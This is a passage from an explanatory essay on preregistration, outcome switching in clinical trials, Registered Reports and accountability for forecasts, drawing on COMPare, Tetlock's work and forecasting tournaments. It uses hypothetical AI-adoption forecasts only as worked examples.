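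A larger review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), reached a similar figure. It combined 70 articles covering 6,314 studies and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 50% to 75% had at least one in a secondary outcome. These ranges express uncertainty about the average, and individual samples varied much more. The review searched for evidence from every discipline but found almost none outside medicine. It was meant to count only undisclosed departures from plans filed in advance, but it counted discrepancies of any kind because many of the articles did not report whether researchers had disclosed the change or when they had registered the study.

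Most of that evidence concerns trials from before 2015, and journals have had time to improve since. *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, by Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, examined a random sample of 130 randomized trials published in 2024. Sixty-nine (53%) had registered on time, even with a grace period of almost 30 days. The other 61 included 27 that had registered late, with a median delay of 632 days, 28 that did not mention registration, and two that gave the registration number of a different trial.

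Of the 69 trials registered on time, 24 (35%) had a substantive discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes. Another eight could not be judged because the article or the registry was not specific enough about the primary outcome. The remaining 37 trials, 28% of the original 130, were registered on time and reported their registered primary outcome. The sample is small and a single researcher checked it, but it shows no sign that discrepancies have become rarer since Jones and colleagues' review.

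### Letters to five journals

Researchers have counted these mismatches many times but rarely try to get them corrected. The 2023 review found only one article that described an attempt. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports a direct test of what happens when someone tries. A team at Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and wrote to the journal about each trial it judged misreported. All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline for reporting trials. CONSORT allows researchers to change an outcome after the trial begins if the article discloses the change and gives a reason.

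The team spent between one and seven hours on each trial. They looked first for a protocol dated before the trial began, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a public one, so they used the registry for the rest. If a trial's authors had declared a change, the team counted it as correct reporting. Even so, 58 trials needed a correction. This rate is much higher than in the reviews because the team also checked secondary outcomes and looked for additions. Only 13 trials had left out a primary outcome, but the articles contained an average of more than five new outcomes that their authors had not identified as new.

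| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, all online and some in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

Several editors thought that checking was someone else's job. The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry and the protocol, though this can take up to seven hours. *JAMA*'s editors thought inaccurate entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. Both journals also cited a lack of space, although their articles each included several unplanned outcomes.

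The editors of *Annals* made a better argument, that specifying outcomes in advance is important but "not an altar at which to worship," because the planned outcome sometimes turns out to be a poor one. They are right, but the letters objected only to changes that the authors had not disclosed. Goldacre and colleagues themselves added two outcomes at the end of the project that were not in their protocol, and they reported the change in the article.

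In a second *COMPare* paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyzed how trial researchers responded to the 23 published letters. Twenty teams replied. Some said that trials are hard to run, that they had no vested interest in the result, or that the discrepancy made no difference to the main finding. Eight teams acknowledged a specific discrepancy, most with caveats. Three teams apologized for not having updated the registry to match the article, but doing so would have hidden the change from everyone who didn't read the version history.

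One team, which had run a trial of blood pressure drugs, gave a more serious defense. It wrote that it had published a detailed analysis plan before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. If so, the team could not have picked outcomes to suit the results. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT still requires authors to disclose any change made since the trial began, and that this trial had several conflicting sets of outcomes on file. The team's defense may well be sound, but readers of the original article could not have judged it because they weren't told that anything had changed.

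Goldacre and colleagues were judging replies to their own criticism, so their verdict on those replies is not neutral. But they seem to have checked the trials carefully. They put every coding sheet online and invited people to find errors, and they know of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they reported.

### What a mismatch costs

A registry makes outcome switching detectable, but it does little to deter it unless someone compares the entry with the article and the authors face consequences for any mismatch. Goldacre and colleagues made this comparison for 58 trials. Only one received a correction, and in most cases the journal's readers never learned that anyone had objected.

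Journals seem to have had the most success with the parts of the rule that are easiest to check. An editor can see at a glance whether a manuscript has a registration number, and Trinquart and colleagues estimate that the share of published trials with any registration rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Checking whether researchers registered in time takes a little more effort, because the editor has to compare two dates. Across the studies in the same review, only about 20% of trials had been registered in time. Comparing the registered outcomes with the published ones can take hours, and as late as 2024 about a third of the trials registered on time had a discrepancy. Other explanations are possible, but one would expect this pattern if researchers comply most where they are most likely to get caught.

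The *BMJ* study shows that the penalty can be small even when an editor catches a violation. Blanco and colleagues followed 176 trials that had been submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021 without timely registration in an accepted registry. The *BMJ* published one of them, whose authors explained that their first attempt to register had failed because of an incorrect email address. Other journals published 154 more. Of the 155 published trials, 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations, and only 24 were reported in articles that openly acknowledged the problem.

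Some of the authors may not have known that they were breaking it. Between 2021 and 2023, the *BMJ* gave authors the option of stating whether they had registered in advance. Of 72 authors of late-registered trials who answered, 60 wrongly said that they had. Blanco and colleagues suggest that some of them misunderstood the question or thought that approval from an ethics committee was enough. (They also admit that they did not preregister their own study.)

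No one systematically checks the journals either. The ICMJE cannot assess whether journals that claim to follow its recommendations actually do. It published a list of these journals until April 2025, when it withdrew the list because of doubts about its accuracy. In Cristea and colleagues' sample, 24 of the trials without timely registration had appeared in journals whose instructions to authors required it.

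Blanco and colleagues propose that every article print the registration date next to the date the first patient enrolled, so that anyone can easily see whether the researchers registered in time. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* already recommends that authors report the name of the registry, the trial's number and the registration date. Journals could also print the primary outcome, as registered before enrollment, beside the one the article reports. Readers could then easily see a switch without opening the registry.

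## Preregistered studies in psychology and economics

Psychologists and economists have adapted the clinical trial registry to their own research. What they call preregistration ranges from a few lines to a full plan reviewed by outside experts, so evidence about one form is of little use in judging the others.

### One study registered in three ways

*A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre-registrations Critique* (Simonsohn, 2024) describes a preregistration in which researchers planned to have participants circle either "I" or "we" pronouns and then test their memory for where things were. They predicted that circling "we" would improve this memory, especially among white participants.

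A bare preregistration of this experiment might give only the dates, the outcome ("memory"), and the question of whether thinking about oneself or one's group affects memory. Economists often register trials in little more detail. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) call the required fields of the American Economic Association's registry, the main one in economics, "skeletal." Researchers can attach a detailed plan, and about half do. Psychologists generally expect any preregistration to include a plan.

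A pre-analysis plan for the same experiment would leave much less open. It might specify that the researchers will stop recruiting once 130 people have finished, and will exclude only people who missed more than a tenth of the pronouns. Each person's score would be the number of items they placed correctly. The main test would compare the two groups' average scores, and one further test would check whether the difference is larger among white participants. The plan would also specify how to handle missing answers and might include the analysis code. The real preregistration fell between these two versions. It fixed the hypothesis, the outcome, the two conditions and a target of 130 people, but it didn't mention exclusions and was unclear about the analysis.

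For a Registered Report, the researchers would send the detailed plan to a journal before collecting any data. Reviewers might object that 130 people are too few to detect a difference between white participants and others, and ask for 400. Once the plan satisfied them, the journal would promise to publish the article whatever the results, as long as the researchers followed the plan. Unlike simply filing a plan, this process lets outsiders criticize the study while the researchers can still change it, and it ensures that a disappointing result won't prevent publication.

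### How much the plans leave open

According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, a plan should be specific (describe every phase of the research), precise (allow only one interpretation of each part) and exhaustive (rule out doing anything else). "We will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale" fails this standard because the researchers could drop some of the scale's questions or combine the answers in whichever way gives the best result.

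*The potential of preregistration in psychology*, by Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, examined 300 preregistrations and the resulting papers. Each study had earned either a journal's preregistration badge or a $1,000 prize from the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that runs a popular registry, the OSF. The plans often lacked methodological details that someone would need to carry out the study properly from the plan alone. They were generally better at explaining how the researchers would measure their variables than at explaining the rest of the study. There was no sign that the plans improved over time.

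Longer and more structured registration forms usually produced more usable plans, but Simonsohn found a flaw in this comparison. About 85% of the plans filed on the OSF came from the prize contest, whose organizers checked them for completeness and let researchers revise them. The plans on the shorter form, from the site AsPredicted, came from ordinary published papers. Simonsohn has a stake because he helped design AsPredicted, but he is right that the comparison can't separate the effect of the form from the effect of the checking. An earlier paper, *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, has a similar problem. It reports that 53 plans on a structured form restricted researchers' choices better than 53 on a looser one, although neither form removed every choice. The structured form was the one used in the contest, and it also came with an independent check.

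Simonsohn also thinks the coders were too strict. The pronoun experiment's plan scored 8 points out of 100, the lowest of the AsPredicted plans in the sample. Yet its few lines rule out all four freedoms in his published simulation with Simmons and Nelson, such as dropping a condition or choosing between outcome measures. The coders also marked plans down for not specifying a two-sided test at the 5% level, which most readers would assume. Simonsohn prefers short plans because a plan is useful only to people who read it alongside the paper, and few will do so if it is long. His example shows that a short plan can prevent the worst abuses, but this one still left the researchers free to decide whom to exclude.

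Röseler (2025), in *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking*, argues that a plan written in ordinary prose does not fully prevent p-hacking, even for something as simple as a correlation, unless it includes the analysis code. Researchers who register "we will correlate self-esteem with income" can still decide whether to drop the highest earners, whether to use income or its logarithm, and whether to discard incomplete answers or fill them in. Those three choices allow eight different correlations. Code would settle them because it specifies how to handle every participant's data. Röseler's argument concerns what prose plans permit, not how often researchers take advantage of them.

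### What researchers change without saying so

A detailed plan restrains its authors only if they follow it or admit where they didn't. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked all 23 articles that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The articles had 38 plans, but the team had to set 11 aside, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because they lacked basic details such as the sample size or the analysis.

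Of the 27 studies that remained, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed all its departures. The other 24 had at least one departure that the article did not fully disclose. These most often involved the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12), and changing either can help produce a significant result.

However, many departures were probably harmless. Some authors told Claesen and colleagues that reviewers had asked for the changes. Others thought certain steps, such as removing duplicate responses from the same internet address, were too routine to mention. The team changed 14 of its 162 judgments after hearing from the authors. It did not try to estimate how much any departure affected the results. It also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so a study could appear to follow its plan because the plan contained little detail.

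These were some of the first preregistered studies in psychology, and the evidence is mixed on whether researchers have since become more careful. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies preregistered between 2017 and 2020. It found that adherence improved over that period, but 65% of the studies still had undisclosed departures from their plans. Van den Akker and colleagues also found frequent undisclosed departures among their 300 studies, with no improvement over time. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes another analysis, in which only 15 of 92 preregistered studies had fully followed their plans.

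A public plan at least allows outsiders to notice when a study departs from it, as with outcome switching in medicine. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses a psychology paper about pledges whose abstract describes the study as "pre-registered." The plan did not contain the analyses behind the paper's statistical evidence, and the paper never mentioned this.

### A retraction over preregistration

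The best-known case of this kind involved a paper about preregistration itself, *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable*, which Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023. Four laboratories each produced new findings, and all four then tried to replicate them using preregistration, large samples and openly described methods. About 86% of the attempts succeeded. By comparison, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a large study of older findings, replicated 151 of 274 claims, or 55%. Protzko and colleagues concluded that their result justified confidence in these methods. The Center for Open Science, whose director was one of the 17 authors, announced the paper under the title *The reforms are working*.

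Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, objected that the authors had not preregistered the paper's central claim. In March 2024, writers for Spiegeloog, a psychology magazine in Amsterdam, looked through the project's files and found a plan for analyzing the replications but none for the claim that rigorous methods had made the findings replicable. The project had begun as a study of the "decline effect," the tendency of some findings to shrink when researchers repeat the studies.

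The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation that lasted more than seven months. In its notice, quoted in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), the journal said that the measures and analyses behind the claim in the retracted paper's title had not been preregistered, although the paper had stated that they were. The journal also cited a misstatement of the hypotheses the project was designed to test. All the authors agreed to the retraction because their statements about preregistration were incorrect, but they disputed the journal's other concerns.

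The retraction does not mean that the replications failed. But the paper could not show that the recommended practices caused the high success rate, because every laboratory used all of them and there was no comparison group. Preregistration could not have fixed this. The success rate might have come from the large samples, or from the choice of findings that were easy to replicate. Some of the most prominent advocates of preregistration also co-wrote the paper. If they could misdescribe what they had preregistered, other people's claims to have preregistered a study are weak evidence until someone has checked them against the plan.

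### Preregistered and ordinary studies compared

If preregistration curbs p-hacking, preregistered studies should report fewer significant results and smaller effects than similar studies that were not preregistered. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues tested this in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* by pairing 193 preregistered studies with 193 that were not preregistered. They matched each preregistered study with a paper from the same year, using the number of shared references to judge how closely the two were related. They excluded Registered Reports to isolate the effect of preregistration.

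Van den Akker and colleagues found no detectable difference between preregistered studies and others in the share of positive results or the size of effects. On average, 69% of results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies (an average correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.36), but the gap could be due to chance. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and were more than twice as likely to include a calculation of how many participants were needed. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), a recent proposal to preregister AI experiments, cites van den Akker and colleagues as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but their study did not establish either claim.

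That doesn't mean that preregistration has no effect. Converted into percentages, the uncertainty around the result is wide enough that the true rate for preregistered studies could be anywhere from about 55% to 79%. The researchers also had to count results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies they counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis, while for the others they counted nearly everything in the results section, because ordinary papers often don't make clear which hypothesis matters most. Including minor results probably lowered the rate for ordinary studies, which could have hidden a real difference. (They also departed from their own plan by leaving out hypotheses that predicted no effect, but they disclosed this and reported the planned analysis too, with the same outcome.)

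In economics, Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading journals from 2018 to 2021. They counted a trial as preregistered if its authors had registered it before it ended. Of the 83 articles with preregistered trials, 44 had a pre-analysis plan. The researchers then checked for too many results just above the threshold for statistical significance and too few just below it, the pattern expected if economists were adjusting their analyses to make results significant.

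Registration alone made no visible difference. Among results near the 5% threshold, the share that was significant was about two percentage points lower in preregistered trials, which could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones in preregistered trials, and 1.67 times as likely in the rest.

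Trials with a pre-analysis plan looked better than those registered without one: the share of near-threshold results on the significant side was about ten percentage points lower, and the publication ratio was 1.38 instead of 2.09. This is the most direct evidence that detail matters, but it is fragile. The comparison was not in the researchers' own plan, and they call it exploratory. The ten-point difference appeared at the 5% threshold but not at the 10% threshold. Near the 5% threshold, trials with a plan were also not significantly different from trials that were not preregistered. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore reflect problems with the trials registered without a plan, perhaps because some researchers registered only when a journal required it.

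Brodeur and colleagues also compared vague registrations (e.g., "health outcomes") with specific ones (e.g., "incidence of cardiac arrest"). At the 5% threshold, specific registrations did not have a smaller share of significant results than vague ones. One reason may be that about a third of the results in preregistered articles concerned outcomes missing from the registration. Describing one outcome precisely does little to restrain researchers who report a different one. Economists running randomized trials also seem to p-hack relatively little, so there was little for a plan to prevent.

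### Registered Reports and a parapsychology registry

The differences are much larger when outsiders review the plan first. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues chose the ordinary papers at random from search results for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", according to *Positive result rates in psychology*, a conference version of the study. They did not match the two groups by topic.

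*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) examines a stricter kind of registry in parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. To register a confirmatory study with the Koestler Parapsychology Unit in Edinburgh, researchers must explain how they will exclude data and what result they would accept as evidence. The registry's administrators review each plan and ask for revisions to almost every one. Once testing begins, nobody can change or withdraw the plan.

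Wiseman and Watt compared the registered studies with unregistered studies from the same journals and years. Results supported 16 of 100 registered hypotheses (16%) and 95 of 204 unregistered ones (46.6%). At least one hypothesis was supported in 33% of registered experiments and 63% of unregistered ones. Wiseman and Watt coded the studies themselves, and Watt had co-founded the registry. Another weakness is that 15 of the 53 registered confirmatory studies had no posted results. But even if those 15 tested as many hypotheses each as the others, and results supported all of those hypotheses, the registered rate would rise only to about 40%, still below the unregistered rate.

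Parapsychology is a useful test case because most scientists think psychic ability doesn't exist. If they are right and the experiments are sound, only about 5% of hypotheses should succeed by chance. On that assumption, the unregistered studies produced false positives at about nine times the expected rate, and the registered studies at about three times. Preregistration would have removed most of the excess. Some of the rest may come from faults that preregistration can't fix, such as poor randomization or participants picking up ordinary clues.

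The table also includes two psychology comparisons, one by Schäfer and Schwarz and one by Toth and colleagues, both summarized by Wiseman and Watt. Another comparison comes from a parapsychology journal that ran an early version of Registered Reports from 1976 to 1992. The comparisons did not all count hypotheses in the same way, so the gap within each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

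| Comparison | Type of preregistration | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Filed plans only | 69% | 68% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Filed plans and Registered Reports | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Filed plans and Registered Reports | 48% | 66% |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Reviewed registry | 16% | 46.6% |
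| Parapsychology journal, 1976–1992 | Early Registered Reports | 8.4% | 28.4% |

### Which part makes the difference

The gaps in the bottom half of the table don't prove that strict preregistration stops researchers from fooling themselves, because they could have arisen without any change in how researchers analyze data. Suppose that psychologists test 100 hypotheses honestly and 44 succeed. If journals publish all 44 successes and only two of the 56 failures, 44 of the 46 published results, or 96%, will be positive. Selective publication alone could produce the whole gap that Scheel and colleagues found. To produce the gap in parapsychology, journals would have to publish every success and about one failure in five.

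This would also explain why van den Akker and colleagues found no gap. Both of their groups were papers published in ordinary journals, which could reject either kind for dull results. Registered Reports avoid this filter because the journal accepts them before anyone knows the results. The Koestler registry mostly avoids it too, since researchers can post their results there even if no journal will publish them.

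Wiseman and Watt emphasize scrutiny more, suggesting that registries reduce questionable practices only when someone examines the plans closely and researchers can't hide a study afterwards. Their data can't show whether they are right, because the Koestler registry both reviews plans and makes failures visible. A registry that posted every result but reviewed no plans would help separate the two effects.

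Differences in authors and topics probably also explain some of the gap. Cautious researchers may be more willing to preregister, and someone who doubts a hypothesis has good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication whatever the result. Many early Registered Reports were attempts to replicate findings that other psychologists already distrusted. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, reduced this problem by matching each of 170 Registered Reports with two similar ordinary papers. The Registered Reports still had fewer supported hypotheses. But even papers on the same topic can test hypotheses that are not equally likely to be true, and O'Mahony concludes that the causal effect remains unknown. None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to a format.

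Of the components, accepting or posting results regardless of how they turn out has the strongest support. The evidence that this makes more failures public is fairly strong, since the gaps are large, appear in two fields and have an obvious mechanism. The evidence that it makes researchers more honest with their data is much weaker. O'Mahony looked for HARKing directly and found some in ordinary papers and none in Registered Reports, but she examined only 12 of each.

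The case for detailed plans rests more on logic than on measured results. Readers can't use a vague plan to detect a change that it doesn't rule out, but the main statistical evidence that detail reduces p-hacking is one exploratory comparison among 83 economics articles. The economics data show no benefit from registration without a detailed plan. Even the fuller plans that psychologists file have not detectably lowered the share of positive results when nobody reviews the plans and journals can still reject papers with negative results.

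## How experts explain away predictions that are on record

A detailed plan lets readers see whether researchers changed a test after learning the result, but it doesn't stop anyone from keeping to the test, failing it, and arguing that the failure doesn't count. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how political experts do this. In the second of the paper's two studies, experts forecast the futures of the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada and stated their confidence. Tetlock contacted them again years later. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, South Africa had ended white rule, and Quebec was still part of Canada.

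Tetlock showed the experts their original forecasts and how confident they had been, whereas the students in Fischhoff and Beyth's study did not see theirs. Experts who had been wrong still rated the soundness of their understanding of the situation almost as highly as those who had been right. Their ratings ran from 6.3 to 7.1 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.5 to 7.6 for the others.

The small gap doesn't prove bias by itself. One missed forecast can be bad luck, and some of the experts who were right were probably lucky, so the two groups may have understood these countries about equally well. The reasons the experts accepted for their misses are better evidence of bias.

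### Four defenses

Tetlock describes four defenses that protect a theory from a failed forecast. A hypothetical forecast about AI can illustrate them. A forecaster predicts that at least one of the ten largest US insurers will settle most of its claims without human review by the end of 2028, and none does.

She might say that background conditions changed when two large states passed laws requiring a person to approve every claim. Someone who had expected white rule in South Africa to last could say that the collapse of communism in Europe removed one of the government's reasons for clinging to power. This defense is fair if the forecaster named the condition beforehand, or if the condition clearly decided the outcome and lay outside the theory. A new law is no evidence against a theory about what AI systems can do, but a theory about how quickly businesses will adopt AI should have allowed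 for new laws.

Another defense is that the event almost happened. Tetlock's examples include the coup attempt by Soviet hard-liners in August 1991, which might have kept the Communist Party in power, and Quebec's 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. The AI forecaster might point to an insurer that settled 48% of its claims automatically. A near miss deserves some credit when independent evidence, such as a vote count, shows how near it was. It is much harder to say how close the coup came to succeeding. A forecaster should also be as willing to admit when her successes were close calls. The experts in the paper's first study tended to resist the idea that history had nearly taken a course their theories ruled out.

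The forecaster could also say that the event will still happen, only later ("An insurer will get there by 2030"). Someone who had predicted Quebec's secession could say the same in 1997, since Quebec could still leave. This is reasonable if her theory was mainly about the direction of change and there are signs of movement. But she should give a new date and accept that she got the old one wrong. Timing is often the main point of an AI forecast, because a company or government may prepare very differently for an event in 2028 than for one in 2040.

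The last defense is that politics cannot be predicted. An AI forecaster might similarly say, "Nobody can foresee how companies will use a new technology." That may well be true, but then she shouldn't have been confident in her forecast. The defense also applies to the forecasts she got right and to the next one she makes. It is most convincing from people who said it before they knew the outcome and gave probabilities that reflected it.

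### Forecasting tournaments

The experts' forecasts were confidential, so Tetlock's study tested a private record combined with a reminder. It can't show what the experts would have said if colleagues and newspapers could have seen their misses. Few experts may be willing to take part if their forecasts were public. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to cooperate with a larger study, published in 2005, that collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts.

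In a forecasting tournament, competitors give probabilities for the same questions, and the organizers score them by a rule fixed in advance. The organizers ask many questions over several rounds, and the winners and losers are public. Tetlock and colleagues argue that someone who loses one round can play down the result, but that the pressure to reconsider builds if they keep losing.

The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. If she makes ten such forecasts and eight of the events happen, her average is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Her average would have been 0.20 if she had said 100% every time and 0.25 if she had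 said 50%. She does best by giving the probability that matches how often the events happen.

The score makes no allowance for near misses. Someone who gave Quebec an 80% chance of voting to leave would score 0.64 no matter how close the vote was. This is harsh on a single question, but over hundreds of questions near misses and narrow successes should roughly balance out.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, ran the best-known tournament from 2011 to 2013. Five research programs competed on more than 200 questions, ranging from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, won. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts, and it outperformed the simple average of forecasts by untrained people working alone by 60%.

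The project also ran experiments within the tournament, randomly assigning forecasters to different conditions. Training them to avoid common errors, letting them work in teams and letting them trade in prediction markets each improved accuracy by about 10%. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in four years of tournaments.

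Each year the project also put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters." Their scores didn't fall back toward the average the following year, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky. Repeated scoring can therefore identify skill in a way that three or four famous predictions can't.

There is less evidence that tournaments make people more candid about their mistakes. Tetlock and colleagues only "suspect" that participants in polarized debates would learn to make more careful claims. They cite a finding that the project's forecasters were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters, but these people were not typical of public commentators. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes 743 participants who were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the general population. Probably few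 of them had built a career on one theory of world politics, so they had less to lose by changing their minds.

Tournaments might also soften political disagreement. The abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) suggests that scoring rewards people for adjusting their beliefs to the facts, so opposing views should converge. A summary by Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of the project, reports that people who actively forecast US domestic events in a two-year tournament had more moderate political attitudes than those who did not forecast. This difference may also arise because moderate people are more willing to keep forecasting.

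*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a tournament about threats to humanity's survival. Specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. Karger and colleagues think this fits the idea that people look for evidence supporting their views when they face little risk of embarrassing feedback. It also fits a simpler explanation, that these people sincerely believed AI would become dangerous only after it had become much more capable. In either case, forecasters feel little pressure today from scores that are decades away.

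### Registering the theory along with the forecast

A tournament score shows who forecasts well but not why. Two people can both say 80% for opposite reasons, and a forecaster with a good score may have no theory that others could use. In *Registering Theory-Based Predictions in Political Science*, Miller proposes "prediction registration," in which scholars publish dated forecasts with the theory that produced them.

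Political scientists rarely make predictions that anyone could check. Miller starts from a review of 5,559 articles published in leading international relations journals between 1992 and 2014. Of these, 817 contained a prediction, but only 201 predicted events, and only 27 of those gave a period in which the event should happen. Miller read the 27 and, even giving authors the benefit of the doubt, found only 12 with a prediction that could arguably turn out false.

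A scholar who followed his proposal would first predict outcomes for as many of the cases the theory covers as possible, which makes it harder to pick only the easy ones. For each case she would record the predicted outcome and the values of the conditions that should produce it under the theory. She would also choose a scoring method and a baseline to beat, such as a rival theory or a coin flip. Then she would post everything in a public registry that logs later changes. Once the outcomes were known, she or someone else would score the predictions and explain the misses.

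Miller wants scholars to publish forecasts before the outcome is known, partly because the wait can be long. The median event predicted in the 27 articles was eight years away, and one was 78 years away. Publishing early also means that a journal can't reject the article because the prediction failed, as with Registered Reports.

The proposal deals most directly with the defense that background conditions changed. Suppose a researcher's theory is that AI systems improve mainly because companies use more computing power to train them. She registers predicted benchmark scores for 2028, assuming that the largest training runs will use ten times as much computing power as in 2026. If they use only twice as much, she documents this and counts the prediction neither for nor against the theory. Under the same rule, she can't claim success if AI systems reach the scores without the extra computing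 power. Miller uses this rule to answer the worry that governments might act on a forecast and prevent the event.

Someone who lists enough conditions could still void every miss without breaking the rule, because at least one condition will almost always have failed. Readers would need to see how many forecasts the author had set aside and how many remained. Miller also allows scholars to update a prediction if its conditions change, as long as the original stays visible. After a miss, they may revise the theory, discard it, or leave it alone if, for instance, they blame the way they measured the outcome. Registration would make that decision public but wouldn't ensure that it was sound.

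Other critics say that politics is too hard to predict. Miller replies that superforecasters do better than other people, and that 18 of 23 checkable predictions in the 12 articles came true. He acknowledges that the articles' authors may have chosen easy cases. Theories about rare events such as wars are also hard to judge, because there are few forecasts to judge them on. Miller suggests pooling all of a theory's predictions and adding new cases as they arise, which should help in international relations but could take decades. So far he has offered a design and an argument for it, but no test of whether scholars who use it become more honest about their failures.

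### Deciding beforehand how far a miss should count

A forecaster can go further and state in advance how much an outcome will change her mind. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival camps do this before a tournament. For example, defenders and critics of the idea of general intelligence could have agreed how to adjust their confidence depending on whether scores on a standard reasoning test predicted forecasting accuracy. (The results so far favor the defenders.)

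Suppose the forecaster who made the prediction about insurers is 70% confident in a theory that AI will soon take over most routine office work. She thinks the event she predicted has an 80% chance of happening if the theory is true and a 30% chance if it is false. In 100 situations like this one, the theory would be true in 70, and the event would fail to happen in 20% of those, or 14. The theory would be false in the other 30, and the event would fail to happen in 70% of those, or 21. The theory is true in 14 of these 35 misses, so a miss should lower her confidence in it from 70% to 14/35, or 40%. By the same method, a hit should raise her confidence to 56/65, or about 86%.

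These calculations use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. She can check them before the outcome is known. She expects a hit 65% of the time and a miss 35% of the time, and the two updated beliefs, weighted by those chances, average 70%. If the average were different, she would already have a reason to change her mind.

Most experts change their beliefs less than this. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* summarizes Tetlock's 2005 book, which divides experts into "hedgehogs," who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes," who combine many smaller ones. When an outcome surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs changed their beliefs in the wrong direction. After a miss, our forecaster's belief would fall to about 52% if she reacted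 like the average fox, or 64% if she reacted like the average hedgehog, instead of 40%.

Writing the numbers down beforehand stops her from quietly choosing new ones. After a miss, she might decide that her theory had never made the event more than 50% likely. With that one change, her belief falls only to about 63%, and the calculation would feel honest to her. If the 80% is on file, she has to admit she revised it and explain why.

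But the record doesn't show that the 80% and 30% were sensible. If she had written 55% and 50%, a miss would have lowered her belief only to 68%, so she could have looked open-minded with almost no risk of having to change her mind. The calculation also covers only one piece of evidence. By 2028 she will have learned many other things about AI, and some of them may justify a belief well above or below 40%.

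Putting a prediction on record also doesn't stop a forecaster from using one of Tetlock's defenses. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described this problem from experience in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture about research that opponents design together. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a plausible way to reconcile it with her view. When his theory failed a test she had designed, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit."

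Kahneman's explanation is that people reason forward from their theory before a test and backward from the result after it. Before the test, they struggle to think of the small addition to the theory that would accommodate an unwelcome result, so they provisionally accept the test as fair. Once they know the result, the addition is much easier to find. He expected people to go back on such agreements in good faith, and the addition may sometimes be correct. Under a later protocol he helped write, both sides must therefore accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more experiment. A forecaster could similarly promise that if she excuses a miss, she will name a second event that would test the excuse.

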